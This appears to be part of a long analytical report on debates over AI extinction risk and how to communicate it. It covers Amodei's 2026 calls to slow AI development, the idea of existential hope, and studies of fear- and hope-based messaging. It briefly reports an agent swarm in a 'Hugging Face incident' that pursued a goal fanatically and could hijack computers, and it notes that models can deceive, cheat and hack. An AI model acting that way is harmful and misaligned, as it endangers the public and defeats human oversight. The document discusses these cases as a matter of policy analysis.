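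The clearest dispute about accuracy is over what pessimists assume. Amodei wrote that their theory treats an AI as "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", while he sees real models as having complex, humanlike personalities. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. He argued that writers use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it is simple to explain, but that an AI that wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would have just as much use for power.

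This answers the point about a single goal, and Amodei should not have attributed that assumption to everyone who expects disaster. But it doesn't answer his doubt that AI systems will pursue their goals, however many they have, with the ruthless consistency that the theory requires. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its humanlike quirks and act optimally, while Amodei expects training to go on producing characters, some good and some bad. Both were predicting how systems that did not yet exist would behave, so studies of existing models can't settle the disagreement.

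Bensinger was more concerned with what the public hears. He described a "candor gap" between the most frightening paragraphs of Amodei's essay and the average statement from Anthropic, weighted by prominence. Amodei gave his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" in answer to a question on stage, and Bensinger thought nobody outside the field would know what the phrase meant. Amodei had also told lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although he expected powerful AI within a few years.

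Bensinger wrote that a company like Anthropic can believe it has a chance of solving alignment and still say clearly that its technology might kill everyone. He also quoted Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what he thought was politically possible. Readers of the January essay could easily mistake its modest proposals for a sign that Amodei thinks the danger is small. This is the main drawback of speaking soberly, since people judge how serious a threat is partly by how much the speaker asks for.

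The critics have caricatured people too. In the same exchange, Bensinger apologised for summarising the views of Amodei and others sarcastically and mixing in his own criticisms.

Amodei's essay cannot restrict what people say, but his labels are influential because he heads a leading AI company. He did not say whom he meant by "doomerism", so others can apply the word to anyone more worried than he is. Mowshowitz also thought the essay was too gentle to work, writing that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." Amodei mostly used the term "autonomy risks" where Mowshowitz would have written that everyone might die.

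### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "the risks are clearly here" and that transparency laws were no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities threatened banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed that independent testers check the most powerful models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Governments would be able to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

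Amodei kept the same tone in a Bloomberg interview that month, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), saying of his predictions about lost jobs that "my message is definitely not 'doom is coming'". He called swinging between unconcern and panic a mark of immature decision-making, and thought people should approach danger as a surgeon approaches an operation. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown.

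In September, Amodei made slowing down his central demand, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him how fanatically a swarm of agents could pursue a goal. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

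He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that the plan did not mean halting training or technical progress.

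Amodei still thought the proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and hack, so an extra year or two of studying them might greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about research, but governments also need time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate, and they could have started that work with the models of 2023.

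In November, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that included speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The size of the risk, he wrote, depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

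Someone can hold this view and still give a P(doom). Suppose there is a 60% chance that the industry acts carefully, in which case the risk is 5%, and a 40% chance that it acts carelessly, in which case the risk is 50%. The overall risk is 23%, although it would be 5% if everyone made the right choices. A single figure is therefore a forecast of how people will act as well as of the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the dice comparison, since they think people can avoid the danger by not building superintelligence. Amodei disagrees with them about which choice matters most. He thinks it is how people build AI, and he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

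There is no sign that his overall estimate of the risk changed. He put it at 25% in September 2025, and according to the summary published with the June interview, he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still cited the 25% from the year before. He did change his mind about narrower questions, including how fast AI was improving, how soon a swarm could do catastrophic damage and how much researchers could learn from extra time.

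His message and his recommendations changed much more. In January he had thought at most a "slight moderation" of AI development was realistic, and by September he was telling the world to slow down. He had also become blunter, saying in an interview that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (Kent, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, CBS News). Amodei had promised to support stronger action once there was stronger evidence, so he can fairly say that he followed his own rule. But following it meant that he called for a slowdown only after AI had begun to speed up its own development, which left less time for the coordination he now wanted.

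### Reform without assuming superintelligence

Amodei is sober in his tone and use of evidence, but he still expects AI to surpass people at almost everything within years. Others are more cautious about the forecast itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it almost as a separate species.

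Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, developed this into a programme for reform. They accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the speed of that change to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how capable the models become. They say many AI chief executives take the opposite view, that superintelligence will overcome any obstacles to adaptation.

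The two sides therefore see slow institutions differently. In June, Amodei compared policymakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and feared that AI would advance faster than they could respond. Kapoor and colleagues think established institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also treat alignment as only one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

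People can support much of this whatever their P(doom), because better defences for computer systems and hospitals protect against criminals as well as rogue AI. They disagree over whether the slowness of people and organisations would still protect society from a system that acts on its own. A hospital can take years to adopt a new AI tool, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not have to wait for their targets to adopt anything. If future systems can do most of their damage without waiting for adoption, society will have to build resilience before they arrive, and Amodei's case for buying time becomes stronger. If they need people and organisations to cooperate at each step, Kapoor and his colleagues are right that society has longer to adapt than Amodei fears.

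## Giving people a good future to work for

Amodei wrote a long essay about what might go right with AI fifteen months before he set out his rules for discussing its dangers. He thought fear would not motivate people enough and that they also needed hope. Hope can mean at least three things, and a person can have one without the others.

### Three things called hope

Hope can mean the belief that things will probably turn out well. It can also mean a goal that someone values, such as a world without malaria, or the belief that one's own actions make a difference.

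An engineer might think humanity has a 5% chance of surviving superintelligence and still badly want her children to grow up in a world where AI has cured most diseases. She might also be working on a way to catch deceptive AI systems, which she thinks could raise the chance of survival to 6%. She expects everyone to die, but she has a goal and a good reason to go to work, since one more percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A colleague who puts survival at 95% because he thinks other people have the problem under control is more optimistic but has less reason to do anything.

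Many philosophers also separate hope from optimism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017). On the standard account, people hope for something if they want it and think it possible, so a patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. But Nietzsche thought people could reasonably hope to change society only if they believed they had more strength "in heart and head" than its current representatives, and he added that they usually overestimate themselves.

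### Existential hope

The phrase "existential hope" comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a short technical paper by two Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015). They wanted to improve Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which a catastrophe short of extinction must be permanent to count as existential. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity escapes, the loss was not permanent, so it is unclear whether an existential catastrophe ever happened by Bostrom's definition.

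They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units if it is free and nothing under the regime, and the chance of escape is 2%. The takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 2, so it is a catastrophe even if people later escape.

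An escape would raise the value from 2 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J.R.R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably one. An existential hope is the chance of such an event, so it can exist even if nobody feels hopeful.

People can have this kind of hope even if they think humanity will probably not survive. If the chance of survival is 1% and a new alignment method raises it to 90%, the expected value of the future grows about ninetyfold. If the chance was already 85%, raising it to 90% increases the expected value by only about 6%. If the pessimists are right about the danger, an alignment breakthrough would therefore be a eucatastrophe rather than just good news.

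The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, gave the phrase "existential hope" a warmer meaning. Its president, Allison Duettmann, founded the website ExistentialHope.com, named after the paper. Moore (2018) quotes her as wanting people to move from "fatalism in the face of doomsday" to an "intelligent optimism" that great futures are within reach. In *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, the institute offered a small cryptocurrency prize for a better word than "eucatastrophe", because many people hear it as an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe".

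Foresight also asked people to describe the futures they wanted. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) collected scenarios from a workshop in San Francisco. One had flying electric bicycles and unlimited clean energy, with climate change and corporate control of AI as obstacles. Another, called "Good Singularity", listed signs of progress within ten years, including fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress. But it assumed that AI would be aligned with human values, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

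Some people who warn about AI are also interested in such work. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a $485,000 grant to expand the programme and create "compelling, actionable visions".

The philosopher SJ Beard uses "existential hope" differently again. In a talk announced by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Beard worked for a decade, existential hope is the possibility that humanity can foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, writes that hope in Beard's book comes from courage, curiosity and compassion rather than optimism, and that Beard criticises striving for utopia. People who recommend existential hope may therefore disagree about whether anyone should describe ideal futures.

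### What Amodei hopes for

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the best-known hopeful account by someone who also warns of catastrophe. It describes what the world might look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives "if everything goes right".

Amodei's most detailed argument is about medicine. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Scientists could often have made these discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is scarce, and that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He thinks 50 to 100 years of progress could fit into five to ten years, but doubts that a century of progress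 could fit into one, because experiments on cells and patients would still take time.

By then, Amodei suggests, medicine might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, cut cancer by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He says death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. His figure for cancer therefore requires AI to do more than speed up a century of ordinary progress.

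He is less confident about politics and work. He calls his ideas for improving democracy vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and he has no clear answer for how people would support themselves once AI could do almost everything more cheaply.

Amodei also explained why he had said so little about the benefits before. Market forces would probably deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's choices could change the risks. Praise for AI from an AI company can sound like propaganda. He disliked leaders who talk as if they were prophets bringing salvation, and he thought that a science-fiction tone made the claims seem unreal to most people. (One of Foresight's scenarios, with fish ponds aboard spaceships, has some of that tone.)

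Amodei wrote the essay anyway because "there has to be something we're fighting for". In January 2026, he added that neither the people who want to speed AI up nor those who want to make it safe had offered anything inspiring.

### What a goal adds to a warning

Knowing that AI could kill everyone isn't enough to choose a future to work for, because very different futures would avoid extinction, including a world dictatorship that banned computers. A picture of success helps people choose between them and notice work that nobody is doing. For example, if the goal is for everyone to have new medicines, somebody has to work out how poor countries will get them, which alignment research won't settle.

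The prospect of a good future may also attract people whom a warning would not. Someone who has never worried about superintelligence may want a cure for a parent's Alzheimer's disease. Amodei wanted to describe an outcome that leaves everyone better off, so that people would "rise above their squabbles". He thinks common moral intuitions lead towards it. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and they can easily go from there to wanting to protect everyone's children and working together to do so.

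These two advantages conflict, however. Nearly everyone can support a future with fewer dying children, but that goal is too vague to settle many decisions. A picture detailed enough to guide people's work will put some of them off, and Amodei admits that his own reflects political choices that not everyone will share. The Statement on AI Risk could unite rivals partly because it proposed no policy. People can also agree on the goal but disagree about how to reach it, since those who want AI as fast as possible want the cures too.

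Supporters of a shared picture of the future can even impose it on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Camus thought that hopes for social utopias tended to be dictatorial. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest a goal that avoids much of this danger because it doesn't require people to agree on an ideal society. They say people can increase existential hope by steering towards a world that is well prepared for whatever obstacles come.

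### Picturing the goal, then the obstacle

In *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change*, Oettingen and Schwörer (2013) reviewed more than 15 years of research and concluded that imagining a good outcome, on its own, tends to make people work less for it. Overweight women who fantasised more positively about losing weight lost fewer pounds over a year. People prompted to have positive fantasies felt less energetic, had lower blood pressure and made less effort than people who had questioned their fantasies. Such fantasies also made people less willing to give money, effort or time to charity. Oettingen and Schwörer think people enjoy the success in advance and so feel less need to work for it.

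They recommend mental contrasting, which means picturing the desired future and then the obstacle in the way. Someone who wants to end a quarrel might imagine being friends again, then think about the shyness that has kept them from phoning. Psychologists call picturing only the good future "indulging" and thinking only about the obstacles "dwelling".

By this account, describing only the diseases AI might cure encourages indulging, and listing only the ways it could kill everyone encourages dwelling. A speaker who wants people to act should describe the cures and then the unsolved problems that stand in the way. Amodei covered both, but mostly in separate essays. Gloom may help, since in six studies people in a sad mood were more likely than others to contrast the future with its obstacles without being told to.

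Mental contrasting may discourage people who think humanity probably won't survive. In one experiment, students named their most important problem with another person and said how likely they were to solve it. After mental contrasting, those who expected to succeed felt more energetic and acted at once, while those who expected to fail lost energy and put it off. Students who only imagined success or only dwelt on the obstacles did not change, whatever they expected. Oettingen and Schwörer see the loss of energy as a benefit, because it helps people drop unrealistic wishes and spend their effort elsewhere. But someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 1% would have no other goal to pursue if everyone died, and may have good reason to keep trying.

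People who think humanity is unlikely to survive can choose a smaller goal to work for. An engineer who gives humanity a 5% chance might have a 70% chance of finishing her method for catching deceptive systems. She can picture the finished method and the bug that is delaying it without pretending that survival is likely.

It is also unclear how much the technique helps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 studies in which people also planned what to do when the obstacle arose. The average benefit was about a third of a standard deviation, or a quarter after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. At the lower figure, a typical participant would do better than about 60% of people who didn't use the technique. The two largest studies, which had 87% of the participants and used a short online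 exercise, found a benefit of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the benefit depended on how likely people thought success was. But participants' expectations were above the middle of the scale in every study that reported them, so the results can't show what happens when people think success is unlikely. *Mental contrasting as a behaviour change technique* suggests that people who doubt they will succeed might still change their behaviour if they value the goal highly, as with long-term weight loss. Preventing extinction would fit that description, but all 24 studies concerned goals like passing a course or eating better, which depend far more on one person's effort.

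### Whether hope leads to wishful thinking

Schopenhauer thought hope distorts judgement because it makes what people wish for seem probable. Descartes even defined hope as a desire together with a disposition to think the outcome likely. A person who spends years describing a world without disease may come to expect it and so take fewer precautions.

Advocates of hope can reply that people can value a goal highly without raising their estimate of reaching it, as the engineer does. This shows that hope doesn't have to distort judgement, though it may still usually do so. To guard against this, people can write down their estimate before imagining the good future and, if it later rises, ask what new evidence they have. Schopenhauer conceded that hope can motivate and support the intellect, so giving it up entirely would mean losing that benefit.

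### Whether a good future is a reason to hurry

If AI could cure most diseases, more people would die with every year of delay. In November 2026, Amodei gave AI's "great benefits" as one reason not to pause, along with the danger of authoritarian states building it first and his belief that companies can build it safely. He also admitted that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

A rough calculation shows why the benefits of AI can also be a reason to slow down. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.375 points, and people who also care about future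 generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Those who think a delay would not make AI any safer will still want to hurry, even if they agree about how good the future could be.

Amodei's own reasoning in *Machines of Loving Grace* supports this reply. If market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway, someone who wants those benefits can do more good by reducing the risk that nobody survives to enjoy them than by making AI arrive sooner.

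Companies that sell AI have an interest in describing a wonderful future, as Amodei himself acknowledged. He thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for praising what one owns. That interest is a reason to check a company's claims, not to reject them. Biologists who don't work for Anthropic can judge whether talent or slow experiments hold back their field. Outsiders are much less able to judge a company's claim that it can reach the good future safely, so they should discount that claim more heavily.

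### Whether Amodei argues for the good outcome

Mowshowitz (2026) criticized that claim about safety in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December 2026. He wrote that the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays was that they open with AI's great potential and the promise that it will turn out well if everyone does their job. He complained that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it."

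Mowshowitz thought Amodei "has to take this position" because it is the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy, the "Race to the Top". Anthropic builds leading models while trying to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors will copy them. The strategy makes sense only if good practices can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and Mowshowitz considered even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He conceded that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

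The complaint is unfair to Amodei's medical forecasts, for which he gives reasons and figures. It is much stronger against his statement that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". In support of that statement, he argues in the November essay that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that well-built AI could help defend against AI that others build carelessly. These are reasons to think that choices affect the risk, but they don't show how low the best choices could bring it. For example, careful work that cut the risk from 50% to 25% would matter a great deal, but the remaining risk would still be very high.

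Amodei could answer that nobody can prove the safety of systems that don't exist yet, and that Mowshowitz can't prove the opposite. His need to believe in the strategy doesn't make the belief false, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. But a company that is building the technology owes the public more evidence than a critic who isn't. Amodei also puts the chance of disaster at 10–25%, which suggests he doesn't expect everyone to make the right choices. His hopeful essays describe a future worth working for, and he has argued well that people's actions affect whether they reach it. He has not shown that building superintelligence with his recommended methods would be safe enough.

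## How the public responds to fear, hope and everyday harms

People who argue about tone are partly predicting how audiences will react. MIRI expects blunt warnings to motivate people, while Amodei thinks that sensational warnings drive policymakers away and that people need hope as well as fear. Researchers have begun to test such predictions, but the few studies about AI are mostly small. There is far more research on frightening messages about smoking, vaccination and other health risks.

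### When fear moves people to act

A fear appeal describes a threat and then offers the audience a way to avert it. In the most widely used theory, Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, people judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them, then whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a frightened person may then control the danger by taking the action, or control the fear by resisting the message.

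A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may sign up for a course to help them quit, while one who has failed to quit five times may look away. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People may avoid thinking about the topic, turn on the person who warned them, or forget the threat and play it down.

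Scholars have argued for decades about how often fear appeals work. Opponents think they work only in rare cases, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports, and public health bodies disagree about whether to use them. The most comprehensive meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), supports the view that they work. It combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people and found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical person who received the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

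Fear appeals worked better when they told people what they could do, as Witte's theory predicts. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of situation in which fear appeals generally backfired, which weakens support for the idea that fear without a remedy makes matters worse. Individual studies have found fear appeals that backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

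There is also less evidence about what people do than about what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal did not change how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

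Warnings about AI have particular difficulty offering people an effective way to respond. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whatever other people do, but signing a petition or writing to a politician about superintelligence will help only if many others do the same and governments respond. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear works better for actions people take once than for those they must repeat. If that applies to AI, fear should help campaigns collect signatures more than it helps them keep volunteers for years.

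### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

An Oxford master's student, Johanna, compared fear and hope directly in her dissertation. She divided 1,200 Americans at random into four groups, three of which read different versions of an article about AI risk. Every version explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

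Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of the people who read the fearful article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were about a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Each group had about 300 people, so the increase in those who chose 7 amounts to roughly 20 people. The fearful article would probably have had a larger effect if readers had found it as credible as the others.

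She also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does.

In her analysis, people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it made up for this because readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Witte's theory would predict this, since the hopeful article still described a catastrophe but also gave readers reason to think somebody could prevent it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a correlational study, also found that support for legal regulation depended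 largely on how adequate people thought existing policy was.

The fearful article did most to increase support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Fear made people more favourable to a pause, and hope made them less so. Someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want them to stop. Campaigners for a pause may therefore lose support by adding good news, though campaigners for a regulator might not.

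The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months, so any strong feeling seemed to have this effect.

The experiment used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. The hopeful article differed in its facts as well as its tone, which is the usual problem with emphasis framing. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical methods. She also measured opinions right after people read the article, and participants did not have to act on them.

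### Jobs and children compared with extinction

Johanna's articles were all about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked whether campaigners would do better to talk about something else. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

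In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The existential risk messages came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

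This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate every one highly. That also means it can't show how many people a message would persuade to act. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages must still call one the least compelling, and so must someone who would ignore them all. The test also had no control group, so extinction messages could have a useful effect even if it is smaller than that of messages about jobs.

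Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message sharply lowered the average for mental health. In it, a person calls AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, people would have picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A better extinction message might have done well too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

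The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, and two other organisations. They take extinction seriously, which makes it less likely that they biased the research against that theme. They suggest three reasons for its poor result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

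They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected American opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. Nuclear war would be at least as deadly as most disasters people can imagine, but viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is why the film had an effect, extinction from AI may become easier to talk about as people see AI systems do serious damage.

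Many people already worry about AI's everyday harms. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Yet respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

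Worry about jobs may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore have good evidence that opening with jobs works better than opening with extinction, but weaker evidence that it would produce a movement.

Their strategy also depends on what such a movement would demand. They hope that public anger over, say, a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide would lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. An audit could check a model for both kinds of danger, but people can want to protect children without wanting a halt to superintelligence. Campaigners who want a halt would still have to argue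 for it, and Soares would add that listeners may notice the campaigners began with a different issue.

### An evening's argument and a short reading

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 to study how people respond to hearing the full argument for AI extinction risk. Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

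About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

That makes the change look larger than it was. The average estimate, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The effect was largest among people who knew little about the subject:

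| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts changed their answers, so the last row shows little. One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.

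Before Soares spoke, 93% of his audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

Kestin and Soares note that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing a speaker warn of extinction, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no control group that heard a different talk, and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. People also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that their beliefs had changed. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not the argument is correct. The study suggests that an hour of argument can sway interested newcomers,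 but it can't show how people who would never attend such a talk would respond.

In the 2025 survey, Field tested whether a single reading could change experts' views on AI risk. Each participant was randomly given one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk, was the control. Participants' responses to statements about AI risk shifted slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

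The study was too small to rule out that experts can be persuaded. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly spread. With groups that small, a study would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, the average for fear appeals. Some experts objected to the style of the readings, and one dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others disliked forecasts that extended a trend on a graph. For such readers, a more frightening story might have made a warning less credible.

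### Why the results can all be true

The studies measured different things, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several short statements would make people act, and talk of extinction came last. Johanna's experiment and the Harvard survey asked whether people believed in a danger after they had spent time on it, and there talk of extinction raised people's estimates of the risk. A person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still find losing a job a better reason to write to a politician.

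*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives the clearest sign that people can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI off their list.

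The title's claim that they don't care goes too far. A voter who named the cost of living and health care may have ranked AI third, or may think extinction is likely but a few centuries away. But the gap is large enough to show that campaigners need to do more than convince people of the danger. Raising belief from 27% to 40% might gain few votes for AI laws if hardly any of the new believers act on it.

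Attracting attention is also different from getting people to act. Suppose a million people watch a video about extinction and one in 1,000 signs a petition afterwards, while 300,000 watch a video about jobs and one in 200 signs. The extinction video collects 1,000 signatures and the jobs video 1,500. A campaigner who wants signatures would therefore choose the wrong video by counting views, though someone who wants the public to know about extinction might still prefer the first.

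How much time people spend with a message also matters. A one-sentence claim that AI could end humanity gives a stranger almost no reason to believe it, whereas a claim about losing a job needs little explanation. An hour with Soares leaves time for him to give his reasons and answer objections. Extinction may therefore be better suited to a long conversation than to a slogan, although no study has tested the same message at both lengths.

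### What larger climate experiments add

None of the AI studies measured whether people would do anything that took time, effort or money. Climate change researchers have measured this, with far more participants. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text instead.

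Participants reported their beliefs about climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about eating less meat and dairy. They could then have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page funded one tree, up to eight.

Material designed to arouse negative emotions increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other method the researchers tried. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and no method increased that number in the main analysis. Gains in belief and policy support were smaller. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%.

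The gloomy material may have reduced tree planting partly because it took longer. The methods that lowered planting were all among the most time-consuming, and people will spend only a limited time on a survey. When the researchers adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, but five other methods seemed to increase planting. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a message can increase sharing without increasing effort, and weaker evidence that gloom itself makes people do less.

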